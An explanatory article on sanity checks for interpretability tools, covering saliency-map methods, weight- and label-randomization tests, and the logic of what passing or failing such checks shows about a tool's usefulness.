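# Sanity Checks for Interpretability Tools and Evidence That a Tool Is Useful

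## Interpretability tools, sanity checks and usefulness

An interpretability tool takes a trained AI model, often together with one of its inputs, and describes what the model has learned or why it gave a particular output. People want such tools because a neural network computes its answers from millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set by training rather than written by a person. The tools' descriptions are hard to check because there is usually no correct description to compare them with. Sanity checks partly address this problem by testing a condition that any adequate tool should meet, so researchers can reject tools that fail. A tool that passes may still not help anyone do anything, so its usefulness needs separate evidence.

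Looking at an interpretability tool's output is not enough to tell whether the tool explains the model. An edge detector, a classical image-processing program, marks the places in a photograph where brightness changes sharply, so a picture of a bird yields a convincing outline of the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared such outlines with the output of several tools meant to show which pixels mattered to an image classifier, and some were strikingly similar. Yet an edge detector uses no classifier or training data, so it would draw the same outline if the classifier were broken or absent. A viewer who already expects the classifier to rely on the bird will still take the outline as confirmation.

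### What the tools take in and return

A network passes its input through a series of layers, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Many networks apply a ReLU between layers, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An image classifier outputs one score for each class, such as "dog" or "train".

Feature attribution methods score each part of an input by its importance to the output. For an image, these scores form a saliency map, which highlights the high-scoring areas. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂). Each pixel in a color image has three values, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe how the original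 method keeps only the largest absolute value of the three gradients. The map therefore shows how strongly a pixel affects the class score, but not whether increasing its values would raise or lower that score.

Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient passes from the class score back to the pixels. Ordinary backpropagation sets the gradient to zero at any ReLU that received a negative input. Guided Backpropagation also sets the negative parts of the gradient to zero at each ReLU, so the result is no longer the gradient of anything the model computes. Wang and colleagues point out that the method cannot identify negative influence on the output.

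Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of a convolutional network, a common design for images. This layer produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each recording where some pattern occurs in the picture. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a single weight for it, adds the weighted grids together, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image. Integrated Gradients scores individual pixels instead. It moves in small steps from a baseline input, typically all zeros, to the real image, accumulates each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the total change in that pixel's value.

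Two further tools examine activations, often those of language models. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a known label, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present in the activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that this alone gives no evidence about what the model does with the information. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained, without labels, to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A person or another language model then has to work out what each feature stands for. Both the decomposition and the interpretation of its features may be wrong.

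| Tool | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map | A classifier, an image, a class | A score for each pixel |
| Guided Backpropagation | The same | A score for each pixel, from positive gradients only |
| Grad-CAM | The same, plus a choice of convolutional layer | A coarse map of regions that favor the class |
| Integrated Gradients | The same as the gradient, plus a baseline image | A positive or negative score for each pixel |
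| Linear probe | Activations with known labels | A classifier and its accuracy |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large collection of activations | A dictionary of features, and the few active on each input |

### Four claims that people run together

Calling a saliency map a good explanation may mean that it depends on the model, that it is faithful (it matches how the model computes its output), that a person can understand it, or that it improves performance on a task. The edge detector fails the first criterion, dependence on the model, while other methods meet it but fail a later one.

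Adebayo and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps change when the model's weights are scrambled, so the method does depend on the model, but its maps can still be unfaithful. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) modified a standard image classifier by permanently zeroing the weights that connect the lower part of its last feature maps to the layers after them. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of a 224-row image could not affect the output. The modified network was still realistic, with a top-five accuracy of 87.0 percent on validation images, compared with 90.4 percent for the same design without the zeroed weights. They then assembled 200 test images, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the bottom strip. A faithful map would be blank in that strip. On average, the magnitude of Grad-CAM's map inside the strip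 (the square root of its summed squares) was about 22 percent of the magnitude over the whole image.

Grad-CAM's averaging step causes this fault, as *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) had already shown. For example, a feature map might have two positions, with activations of 3 at the top and 4 at the bottom. If the next layer multiplies the top by 2 and the bottom by 0, the class score is 6, and all of it comes from the top. The gradients are 2 and 0, and their average is 1. Grad-CAM applies that average to both positions and returns 3 and 4, which makes the unused position look more important. Draelos and Carin's replacement, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and returns 6 and 0. They proved that, for any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM shows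 exactly which locations in the last feature maps the network used. In the blocked-strip test, HiResCAM correctly left the strip blank. However, it left 61 percent of the image blank when the block had cut off only 24 percent, so it missed pixels that could affect the output.

A faithful description of a network can be useless to a reader. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) note that anyone can give a perfectly complete account of a network by listing every parameter and operation. For ResNet, a popular image classifier, the list would include about 50 million parameters and the 10 billion operations needed to classify one picture. Simplifying the account makes it readable but less accurate. Gilpin and colleagues also relay a warning that people who judge explanations favor simple ones, which can push researchers toward systems that persuade rather than inform.

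An explanation can be faithful and easy to follow and still bring no improvement. The best evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, a simple formula that had either two inputs or eight. Some saw the formula's coefficients, which fully and accurately describe how it works, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone.

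Participants who saw the full two-input formula understood it, since they were the best at guessing its predictions. But their own price estimates were no closer to those predictions than the estimates of people who used the eight-input version with its workings hidden, even though following the formula more closely would have made them more accurate. Transparency also did some harm. The formula badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and in the first two experiments people who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who could not. This harm seems to depend on how users receive the information. In the third experiment, participants wrote down an estimate before they saw the formula, and those who then saw its workings corrected its errors better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note that the apartment was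 unusual nearly eliminated the difference between the groups. The participants were laypeople using a very simple model, so the results may not carry over to engineers debugging a large one, but they do show that understanding a model doesn't guarantee that people will do better with it.

### The parts of a sanity check

Every sanity check has a condition, an altered or null case, a measure of difference and a threshold. The condition is something an adequate tool should satisfy, such as producing output that depends on the model's weights. In the altered case, the right behavior is known in advance. For example, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones to create a null model, a system known to lack what the tool is supposed to find. The measure quantifies the difference between the two outputs, and the threshold is how large that difference must be.

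Spearman rank correlation is one of two common measures for comparing saliency maps. It ranks the pixels in each map by score and compares the two rankings, ignoring the size of the scores. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. The result can depend on whether the researcher takes absolute values first. If the second map is the first with every sign flipped, the rank correlation is −1 on the raw scores and 1 on the absolute values.

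Rank correlation also ignores which pixels are neighbors, while the structural similarity index (SSIM) takes this into account. SSIM slides a small window (five pixels wide in the 2018 tests) across both maps and compares the average brightness, contrast, and pattern of light and dark inside the window at each position. The score, averaged over all positions, is 1 for identical maps and near 0 for unrelated ones. SSIM is therefore better for checking whether two maps show the same shapes, and rank correlation for checking whether they rank the same pixels highest, so a tool can pass on one measure and fail on the other.

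The threshold is often the weakest part of a sanity check. Adebayo and colleagues expected the two outputs to "differ substantially" but set no figure. They did calibrate their measures by comparing gradient maps for 50 photographs with random noise, and both rank correlation and SSIM were within 0.001 of zero. This establishes the score for unrelated pictures, but not how to interpret a score of, say, 0.3, because two maps of one photograph can share outlines for reasons that have nothing to do with the weights. The blocked-strip test avoids this problem because it requires that pixels with no possible effect should get no positive score, which sets the threshold at zero.

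### Useful to whom, for what, and compared with what

A tool is useful if it helps a particular user do a particular task better than the best available alternative would. A claim that a tool is useful is not definitely true or false unless it specifies the user, the task and the alternative.

The ranking of two methods can reverse when the task changes. Draelos and Carin also used both maps to outline objects, and scored them by the area shared between map and object divided by the total area the two cover. Grad-CAM, the less faithful method, scored higher on this task, by 31.8 percent to 29.1 on one network and 29.4 to 28.9 on another. The margins are small, and Grad-CAM probably scored higher because it tends to spread beyond the locations the model used and so covers more of the object. Someone who wants outlines may reasonably prefer it, but it is a worse choice for finding out whether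 a classifier recognizes trains by their tracks.

Users differ in what they can act on. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), a developer choosing training data needs analysis of individual examples, a clinician needs an explanation in terms of clinical features, and an auditor needs a summary of the whole system. Users also differ in how much time they have. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) contrasts a decision at a patient's bedside, which allows very little time to take in an explanation, with a scientist's study of a large dataset, which may allow hours or days.

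Whether an explanation appears useful can depend on what it is compared with. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the formula and its workings priced typical apartments more accurately than people who had no formula. But people who saw only the formula's predictions did about as well, so the gain came from the predictions and the explanation added nothing measurable. Orgad and colleagues describe a similar problem in research on language models, where authors compare a new interpretability method only with other interpretability methods. They recommend comparing it with ordinary techniques, such as rewording the prompt or training the model further. If one of those does the job as well with less effort, the interpretability method has not proved useful for that job, even if it describes the model accurately.

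Usefulness is not the only reason to study a model, and Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work has value before anyone can act on it. But a claim that a tool is useful is about people and their tasks, and tests of that claim vary in how closely they match both. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish experiments with real users on the real task, experiments with laypeople on a simplified task, and automatic scores that involve no people. Automatic scores are the cheapest but are appropriate mainly where earlier experiments with people have shown that the score tracks something people need.

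## What a pass and a fail prove

A sanity check tests a necessary condition, one without which a tool cannot be useful for the stated task. For that reason a failure and a pass support very different conclusions. Suppose that a saliency map can help someone debug a classifier only if the map depends on the classifier's weights. A researcher scrambles the weights, sees that the map stays the same, and reasons as follows:

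1. If the tool is useful for debugging, its maps change when the weights change.
2. Its maps do not change.
3. So the tool is not useful for debugging.

Logicians call this form of argument modus tollens. It is valid, which means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The argument from a pass looks similar but is invalid:

1. If the tool is useful for debugging, its maps change when the weights change.
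2. Its maps do change.
3. So the tool is useful for debugging.

Passing the check doesn't prove that a tool is useful, because dependence on the weights isn't sufficient for usefulness. For example, a program could add up all of a classifier's weights and use the total as the seed for a random pattern of dots. The program would pass the check, since almost any change to the weights would change the pattern, but the dots would not help anyone debug anything.

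Adebayo and colleagues rely only on the valid argument. They point out that every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave the method's output the same. A method is unsuitable for any task that requires its output to respond to one of those changes. They hoped their paper would lead to more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

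### What a failure refutes

A valid argument can still have a false premise. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because scientists need further assumptions to derive a prediction from it. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, writes the problem out as a long conjunction in which the hypothesis and all the assumptions together imply an observation. For a sanity check, the conjunction has at least four parts:

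- The tool is adequate for the task.
- The altered model really differs from the original in a way that should affect the tool's output.
- The measure detects the difference between the two outputs.
- The task needs the property that the check tests.

If all four are true, the researcher will measure a difference. If the researcher measures no difference, at least one of the four is false, but in Duhem's words, "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us".

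A tool may fail a sanity check even though nothing is wrong with it. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) note that when a picture contains only one handwritten digit, even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, so the correct maps for the trained and untrained networks could be nearly the same. The measure used to compare maps can also miss a real difference, for example if two maps differ only in sign and the researcher has taken absolute values. It is harder to establish whether the task needs the property being tested, because no experiment on the tool alone can show this.

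One way to divide the blame is to give each assumption a probability and see how the failure changes it. Suppose that a tool passes exactly when it is adequate and the test is sound, and that these are independent. A researcher who starts with a probability of 0.5 that the tool is adequate and 0.9 that the test is sound will lower the tool's probability to about 0.09 after a failure. A colleague who starts with 0.9 for the tool and 0.6 for the test will lower the tool's probability only to about 0.78, and will mostly blame the test.

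Mayo objects that this approach leaves people free to adjust the probabilities until their favorite hypothesis survives. She thinks researchers can often find out what was responsible, and gives an example from biology. Biologists used to believe that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, the material genes are made of. The agent that causes kuru, a fatal brain disease, seemed to be an exception. Boiling, ultraviolet light and other treatments that destroy viruses and bacteria did not destroy it, but substances that destroy proteins did. Because biologists already knew what each treatment did, they could not easily blame the experiment.

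Researchers can add similar controls to a sanity check. They can confirm that their similarity measure gives unrelated maps a low score, and that another tool's maps change in the same test. They can also confirm that scrambling the weights ruined the classifier's accuracy, although this does not prove that the correct map changed. The best control is a pair of models built so that their correct maps must differ. A tool that fails even with these controls is probably inadequate for any task that needs the property being tested.

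### How much a pass is worth

A pass proves nothing, but it can still be evidence. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio: the probability of the result if the tool is useful, divided by its probability if the tool is useless. The odds that a tool is useful are the probability that it is useful divided by the probability that it is useless. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, then gives:

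odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose one in five tools of some kind is useful, so the prior probability is 0.20 and the odds are 0.25. Useful tools pass an easy check 95 percent of the time, and useless tools pass it 80 percent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, since estimating real ones would take many tools whose usefulness is already known. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the probability that a tool is useful only from 0.20 to 0.23. The likelihood ratio of a failure is 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25, which lowers that probability from 0.20 to 0.06.

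The pass rate for useful tools is 0.95 rather than 1 because a useful tool will sometimes fail a flawed test, which is Duhem's problem. If the condition were necessary and the test never went wrong, the rate would be 1, and a failure would reduce the probability that the tool is useful to zero, as in the valid argument.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the tool is useful |
|---|---|---|
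| None yet | – | 0.20 |
| Passes the easy check | 1.19 | 0.23 |
| Fails the easy check | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Passes five independent easy checks | 2.36 | 0.37 |
| Passes a demanding test | 14 | 0.78 |
| Fails a demanding test | 0.32 | 0.07 |

After five passes, the tool is still more likely to be useless than useful, and the 0.37 probability that it is useful assumes that the checks are independent. Five versions of weight scrambling, each applied to a different layer, probably are not independent, because a useless tool that passes one is likely to pass the others. If the five checks always agreed, the last four would add no evidence, and the probability would stay at 0.23.

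In the table, 70 percent of useful tools pass the demanding test, but only 5 percent of useless ones do. Such a test might require the tool to reveal a flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. A single pass raises the probability that a tool is useful to 0.78, and a tool would need sixteen independent passes on the easy check to exceed that. But failing the demanding test is no stronger evidence against a tool than failing the easy one, because many useful tools fail it too. It therefore makes sense to use quick, easy checks to reject tools and demanding tests to support them.

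A check that every tool passes has a likelihood ratio of 1, so passing it provides no evidence. Yona and Greenfeld worry that weight scrambling is close to such a check, because it may be too weak to distinguish between saliency methods once researchers correct for the choice of task.

### Corroboration and severity

The philosopher Karl Popper also thought that easy passes are weak evidence, but he did not assign probabilities to hypotheses. *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959) argues that observations can never verify a general theory, but that a theory can be "corroborated" by surviving serious attempts to refute it. Agreeing with the known facts is not enough, because anyone can invent a theory that does. The severity of the tests matters more than their number. People have seen a great many black crows, but Popper judges the claim that all crows are black to be less well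 corroborated than the physicist Robert Millikan's value for the charge of an electron. Further successes of the same kind soon add very little corroboration, while a success in a new field can add a lot. By this standard, a saliency method that has passed weight scrambling on twenty image classifiers would gain little from passing on a twenty-first, and much more from helping an engineer find a bug.

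Mayo says that Popper never adequately defined severity, and her book tries to do so. Her minimal requirement is that agreement with a claim is not evidence for it if the method was almost certain to produce that agreement and had "little or no capability of finding flaws" in the claim. She also gives a positive version, in which there is evidence for a claim to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have exposed any flaws in it. In the worked example, the easy check has a 20 percent chance of exposing a useless tool, while the demanding test has a 95 percent chance.

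A nineteenth-century case that Mayo describes works much like a sanity check. A scientist named Playfair found a formula that seemed to connect the densities of chemical elements with their atomic weights. The philosopher C. S. Peirce paired the densities of some elements with the atomic weights of others, so that any agreement could come only from chance, and the formula fitted about as often as before. The formula might still have been true, but the earlier agreement was no evidence for it.

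Mayo illustrates a severe test with bathroom scales. She weighs herself on three scales before and after a trip, and all three show a gain of at least four pounds. They also correctly register three one-pound books when she holds them. The scales might still be wrong about her weight, but it would be a strange coincidence for all three to err in the same way after weighing the books correctly. The books matter because their weight is known, and most saliency maps have never been tested in a comparable way on a case with a known answer.

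These accounts measure how well a claim has been tested, whereas the Bayesian one measures how probable it is. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that a tool is useful, and it then passes the easy check. The probability rises to 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the tool that started at 0.20 and passed the demanding test, so a Bayesian would trust the first tool more. Mayo would say that the claim about the first tool may well be probable but that the check has hardly tested it. Popper goes further, because he holds that the most valuable claims are improbable ones. The claim that a tool will help engineers find a certain kind of bug in half the usual time is more specific than the claim that it will help them somehow, so it is less likely to be true. It could also be proved wrong in more ways, so passing a test can corroborate it more.

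Mayo also criticizes using likelihood ratios alone to measure evidence, and takes an example from the statistician Richard Royall, who defends the practice. Someone shuffles an ordinary deck of cards and turns over the ace of diamonds. This result is certain if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds and has a probability of 1/52 if the deck is normal, so the likelihood ratio favors the trick deck by 52 to 1. Any other card would have favored a different trick deck by the same amount. Royall accepts this, and says that the evidence is real but may be too weak to overcome a reasonable prior belief that the deck is normal. Mayo replies that a procedure that always finds support for a false hypothesis has not tested it. The dispute matters for interpretability research because a researcher can look through thousands of features from a sparse autoencoder, pick the most striking one, and only then decide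 what the tool was supposed to find.

Severity has its own problems when expressed as a number. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that a formal measure Mayo developed with Aris Spanos does not converge as the sample grows unless the threshold for passing rises with the sample size. For sanity checks, though, Mayo's account and the Bayesian calculation lead to the same practical advice, which is to find out how often useless tools pass.

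### Claims that a test could refute

A claim that is too vague to fail cannot be severely tested. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that this problem is common in interpretability research and shows how to improve a claim step by step, using the example of neurons that respond to one kind of thing, such as curves. The claim that these neurons are the "foundation" of how a network works cannot fail, because "foundation" is undefined. A prediction that researchers will find such neurons is testable, but finding them does not show that the network needs them. A better claim is that removing them will make the network less accurate.

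The strongest version of the hypothesis that Leavitt and Morcos give predicts a pattern of results that can distinguish between two explanations. If the network needs its curve neurons, removing one should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing a more curve-selective neuron should reduce it more. If the network relies instead on combinations of neurons, removing the combination that represents curves should reduce accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

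The difference between these claims has mattered in practice. Leavitt and Morcos describe a language model in which researchers found a single neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers removed it, the model's ability to detect sentiment barely changed. In a separate study, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty that discouraged neurons from responding to particular classes. The networks worked about as well without such neurons, and sometimes better. The neurons were real, but their existence was poor evidence that the networks depended on them.

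Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could become part of how people evaluate AI models. Ordinary benchmarks score a model's outputs, so two models can get the same score even if one uses a sound method and the other a fragile one. An interpretability tool might reveal which is which, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The paper calls falsifiability and reproducibility "necessary but not sufficient".

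They illustrate this with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a masculine or feminine form. Suppose that in its training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and that one neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine. The neuron might represent "doctor", in which case the model is choosing a gender by profession, or "male", in which case it shows no such bias. Both interpretations fit every example that resembles the training data, so repeating the test on such examples can't distinguish them. Researchers need to test a woman who is a doctor, because the two interpretations make different predictions about her.

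Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods against their three standards, and none meets all of them. They judge linear probes reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive. Sparse autoencoders are also rated "maybe" for being falsifiable and predictive, but they fail on reproducibility, partly because the features they find depend on their training data. Attention weights, which show how strongly a language model draws on each word, fail on all three. Concept bottleneck models, which make predictions through concepts that experts have labeled, are falsifiable but not predictive, and get a "maybe" for reproducibility. These ratings are a position paper's judgments rather than measurements, and a particular probe or autoencoder might do better or worse.

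### Degrees of faithfulness

Strict tests can also be uninformative, because a test that every tool fails tells researchers as little as one that every tool passes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that tests of faithfulness for language models often have this fault. They find that such tests rest on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
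- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Each assumption gives critics a way to show that a method is unfaithful. They can look for two models that make the same predictions but get different explanations, or for two similar inputs with similar outputs whose explanations differ. They can also delete the words the method scores highest and see whether the model's decision stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg expect such searches to succeed against almost any method. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. A single counterexample therefore shows that a method is not perfectly faithful, which was already likely, but is little evidence of whether the method is faithful enough to use.

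Some researchers recommend asking how faithful a method is, and where. A method might be faithful enough for classifying movie reviews but not for answering questions, or reliable for only some kinds of input. They leave it to the field to work out the exact measures. Claims about degrees of faithfulness can still be precise if researchers set the standard in advance. For example, they could claim that deleting the five highest-scored words will change a classifier's decision on at least 80 percent of movie reviews. A result of 50 percent would refute that claim, but a single exception would not.

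### Whether a necessary condition is really necessary

The last way a sanity check can go wrong is by testing for a property the task doesn't need. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their own check. A network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers and connections, affects how it processes images even before training. Researchers have found, for instance, that a network that starts with random weights can learn to remove noise from a picture or fill in missing parts using only that picture. A tool that ignores the weights might therefore still provide information about the architecture, which could help someone choose between designs, or about the image, as an edge detector does. A tool must depend on the weights to help debug a trained classifier, but not for every use of a picture that looks like an explanation.

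An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the correct answers more and make better decisions. But the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers, so improved user performance does not show that an explanation is faithful.

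The example supports unfaithful explanations less than it seems to, because the highlighting helps only by signaling whether the answer is correct. A label reading "probably wrong" would do that more clearly, and compared with such a label the highlighting would probably not be useful at all. For other tasks, an unfaithful explanation is dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the judge takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning, a convincing but false explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

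Researchers also disagree about whether models that behave identically should receive identical explanations. Leavitt and Morcos say that a saliency method should give the same results for two networks whose outputs match across a dataset. Lee and colleagues say that a main reason to look inside models is that identical behavior can hide different mechanisms. Each requirement can be reasonable for some tasks. Someone who wants to know which pixels affect the output may want the same answer for both networks. An auditor who wants to know whether a model will fail on new kinds of input needs a tool that can tell the networks apart, because networks that agree on one dataset may disagree on another. The auditor would be wrong to reject a tool for giving the two networks different explanations.

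## Testing saliency maps by randomizing the model

The best-known sanity check for saliency maps is weight randomization, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018 along with a test that scrambles the training labels. Researchers have since found that methods can fail weight randomization even when they depend on the model, and that noisy methods can score better because of their noise. They have proposed fixes, but some papers still cite passing the original test as proof that a new method is reliable.

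### How the tests work

Adebayo and colleagues randomized weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, they replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers and drew a new map. They then replaced the next layer's weights as well, and continued toward the image until no trained weights remained. In independent randomization, they replaced one layer at a time and left the others as they were, to find out which layers a map depends on. In both cases they compared each new map with the original.

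The label test changes what the network learns by shuffling the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labeled "coat". The researchers trained a network on these images until it predicted the shuffled labels more than 95 percent of the time. A network can do this only by memorizing the examples, and its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. The researchers then compared its saliency maps with those of an identical network trained on the true labels. If a network retrained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as before, the maps could not be explaining how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

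Most of the experiments used three kinds of network. Inception v3, a large convolutional network, classified photographs from ImageNet. The researchers randomized it in 17 stages. A small convolutional network and a fully connected one classified handwritten digits from MNIST and small pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, the trained convolutional network got 99.2 percent of test images right and the fully connected one got 98.7 percent.

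The researchers measured similarity with Spearman rank correlation, with and without absolute values. For ImageNet they added SSIM and a measure based on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarize the edge directions in each part of a map.

### Which methods passed

| Method | After randomizing the weights | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes | Pass |
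| Guided Backpropagation | No change | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients | The picture looks similar, but its signed rank correlation with the original falls to about zero | Mixed |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. Both methods that failed did so on every network and dataset tested. Guided Backpropagation also produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and for a completely random network.

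The label test gave similar results. After the network had trained on shuffled labels, Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, while Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

Integrated Gradients was harder to judge because the similarity measures disagreed. The map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's shape after the researchers had randomized several stages of the network, and SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values all stayed high. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, because many pixels had switched between positive and negative. The outline survives because the method multiplies its accumulated gradients by the image. Adebayo and colleagues found that the image's structure dominates this product even with random numbers in place of the gradients,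 especially when most of the image is black.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were among the highest of all the methods, close to those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. A researcher who used only SSIM and set a strict threshold would have concluded that all three methods failed.

Adebayo and colleagues present such failures only as "a concrete way to rule out the adequacy of the method for certain tasks".

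### Why edges appear without learning

To explain why some maps resemble the output of an edge detector, Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single convolutional layer. The network slides a filter of 3 × 3 weights over a grayscale image. At each position it multiplies the nine pixels under the filter by the filter's weights, adds the products and applies a ReLU. The network's output is the sum of all the ReLU outputs. Let w(k, l) be the filter's weights, and let a(i, j) be 1 if the ReLU at position (i, j) is on and 0 if it is off. The gradient at a pixel is then

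gradient at (i, j) = Σ a(i+k, j+l) × w(k, l), summed over k and l from −1 to 1.

The gradient in this formula depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are on, and the pixel's brightness does not appear in it. In a uniform area they are all on or all off, so every pixel has the same gradient. At the border between a dark area and a bright one, some may be on and others off, so the gradient may differ.

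A single row of pixels is enough to show the effect. Suppose the filter gives a weight of 2 to a pixel's left neighbor, 1 to the pixel itself and −2 to its right neighbor, and that the row changes from dark (1) to bright (10) halfway along:

| Pixel | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Filter output | 1 | 1 | 1 | −17 | −8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
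| ReLU | on | on | on | off | off | on | on | on |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

(The row continues unchanged in both directions.) The gradient is 1 in both the dark and bright areas and differs only around the edge. The map still marks the edge even though the weights are arbitrary and the network has learned nothing.

This analysis explains how edges can appear without training, but not why Guided Backpropagation keeps them in deep networks when the plain gradient does not. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that a similar principle might hold for several layers. They also cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, who found that Guided Backpropagation seems to partially reconstruct the input image. That would explain why its maps look convincing and change little when the model is randomized.

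### Signs, zeros and pictures

The mixed verdict on Integrated Gradients came out of a dispute. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had reported in an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), that random and trained networks produce visually and quantitatively similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018) that, for their method on MNIST, this result came from two choices in the analysis.

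One choice was to include the black pixels in the correlation. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network's weights are, and nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half of their positions. When they counted only the nonzero pixels, the correlation between the trained and randomized networks' maps fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. They could also explain the remaining 0.4, because multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers gives two maps with an average correlation of 0.42.

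The other choice was to take absolute values of the scores. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to 0.0 even with the black pixels included. In maps that colored positive and negative scores differently, parts of a digit 8 changed sign as the network became more random.

Sundararajan and Taly say they have not shown that the method is trustworthy, only that the evidence against it was faulty. The longer 2018 paper took up their concerns and reported correlations both with and without signs. The two sides now largely agree about the numbers but still disagree about which output to test. The signed scores that an engineer might feed into another program do respond to the weights, but a doctor looking at a picture of absolute values may not be able to tell a trained network from a random one. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people use the pictures rather than the numbers, and that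 researchers need to study how to draw them.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared Integrated Gradients with and without multiplying by the input on an Inception network. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random once the cascade reached the third layer, and their SSIM with the original was about half as high as with it. On sentences, both versions changed after randomization. They recommend looking at both versions to see how much of a map's structure comes from the image. Leaving out the multiplication changes the method, though, because the scores no longer add up to the change in the class score.

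### The task can hide a difference

A saliency map may stay the same after the network is randomized because the correct map stays the same. Yona and Greenfeld describe this problem with a causal diagram. The task determines both the trained network and the images researchers test it on, and the network and the image both affect the map. The task is therefore a confounder, a common cause whose influence can hide the network's effect. They propose comparing the trained and random networks separately on each task in which the image could occur, then averaging the differences, weighted by each task's probability given the image.

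"Confounding" may be too strong a word, since the researchers set the weights themselves and kept the image fixed. But finding no difference on one task does not show that there would be none on another.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which they knew the correct maps would differ. For one task, they deleted the bottom half of 50 percent of the MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On a complete digit, Guided Backpropagation's map for this network was clearly different from its map for a random network. For another task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99 percent accuracy. Given the same image, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

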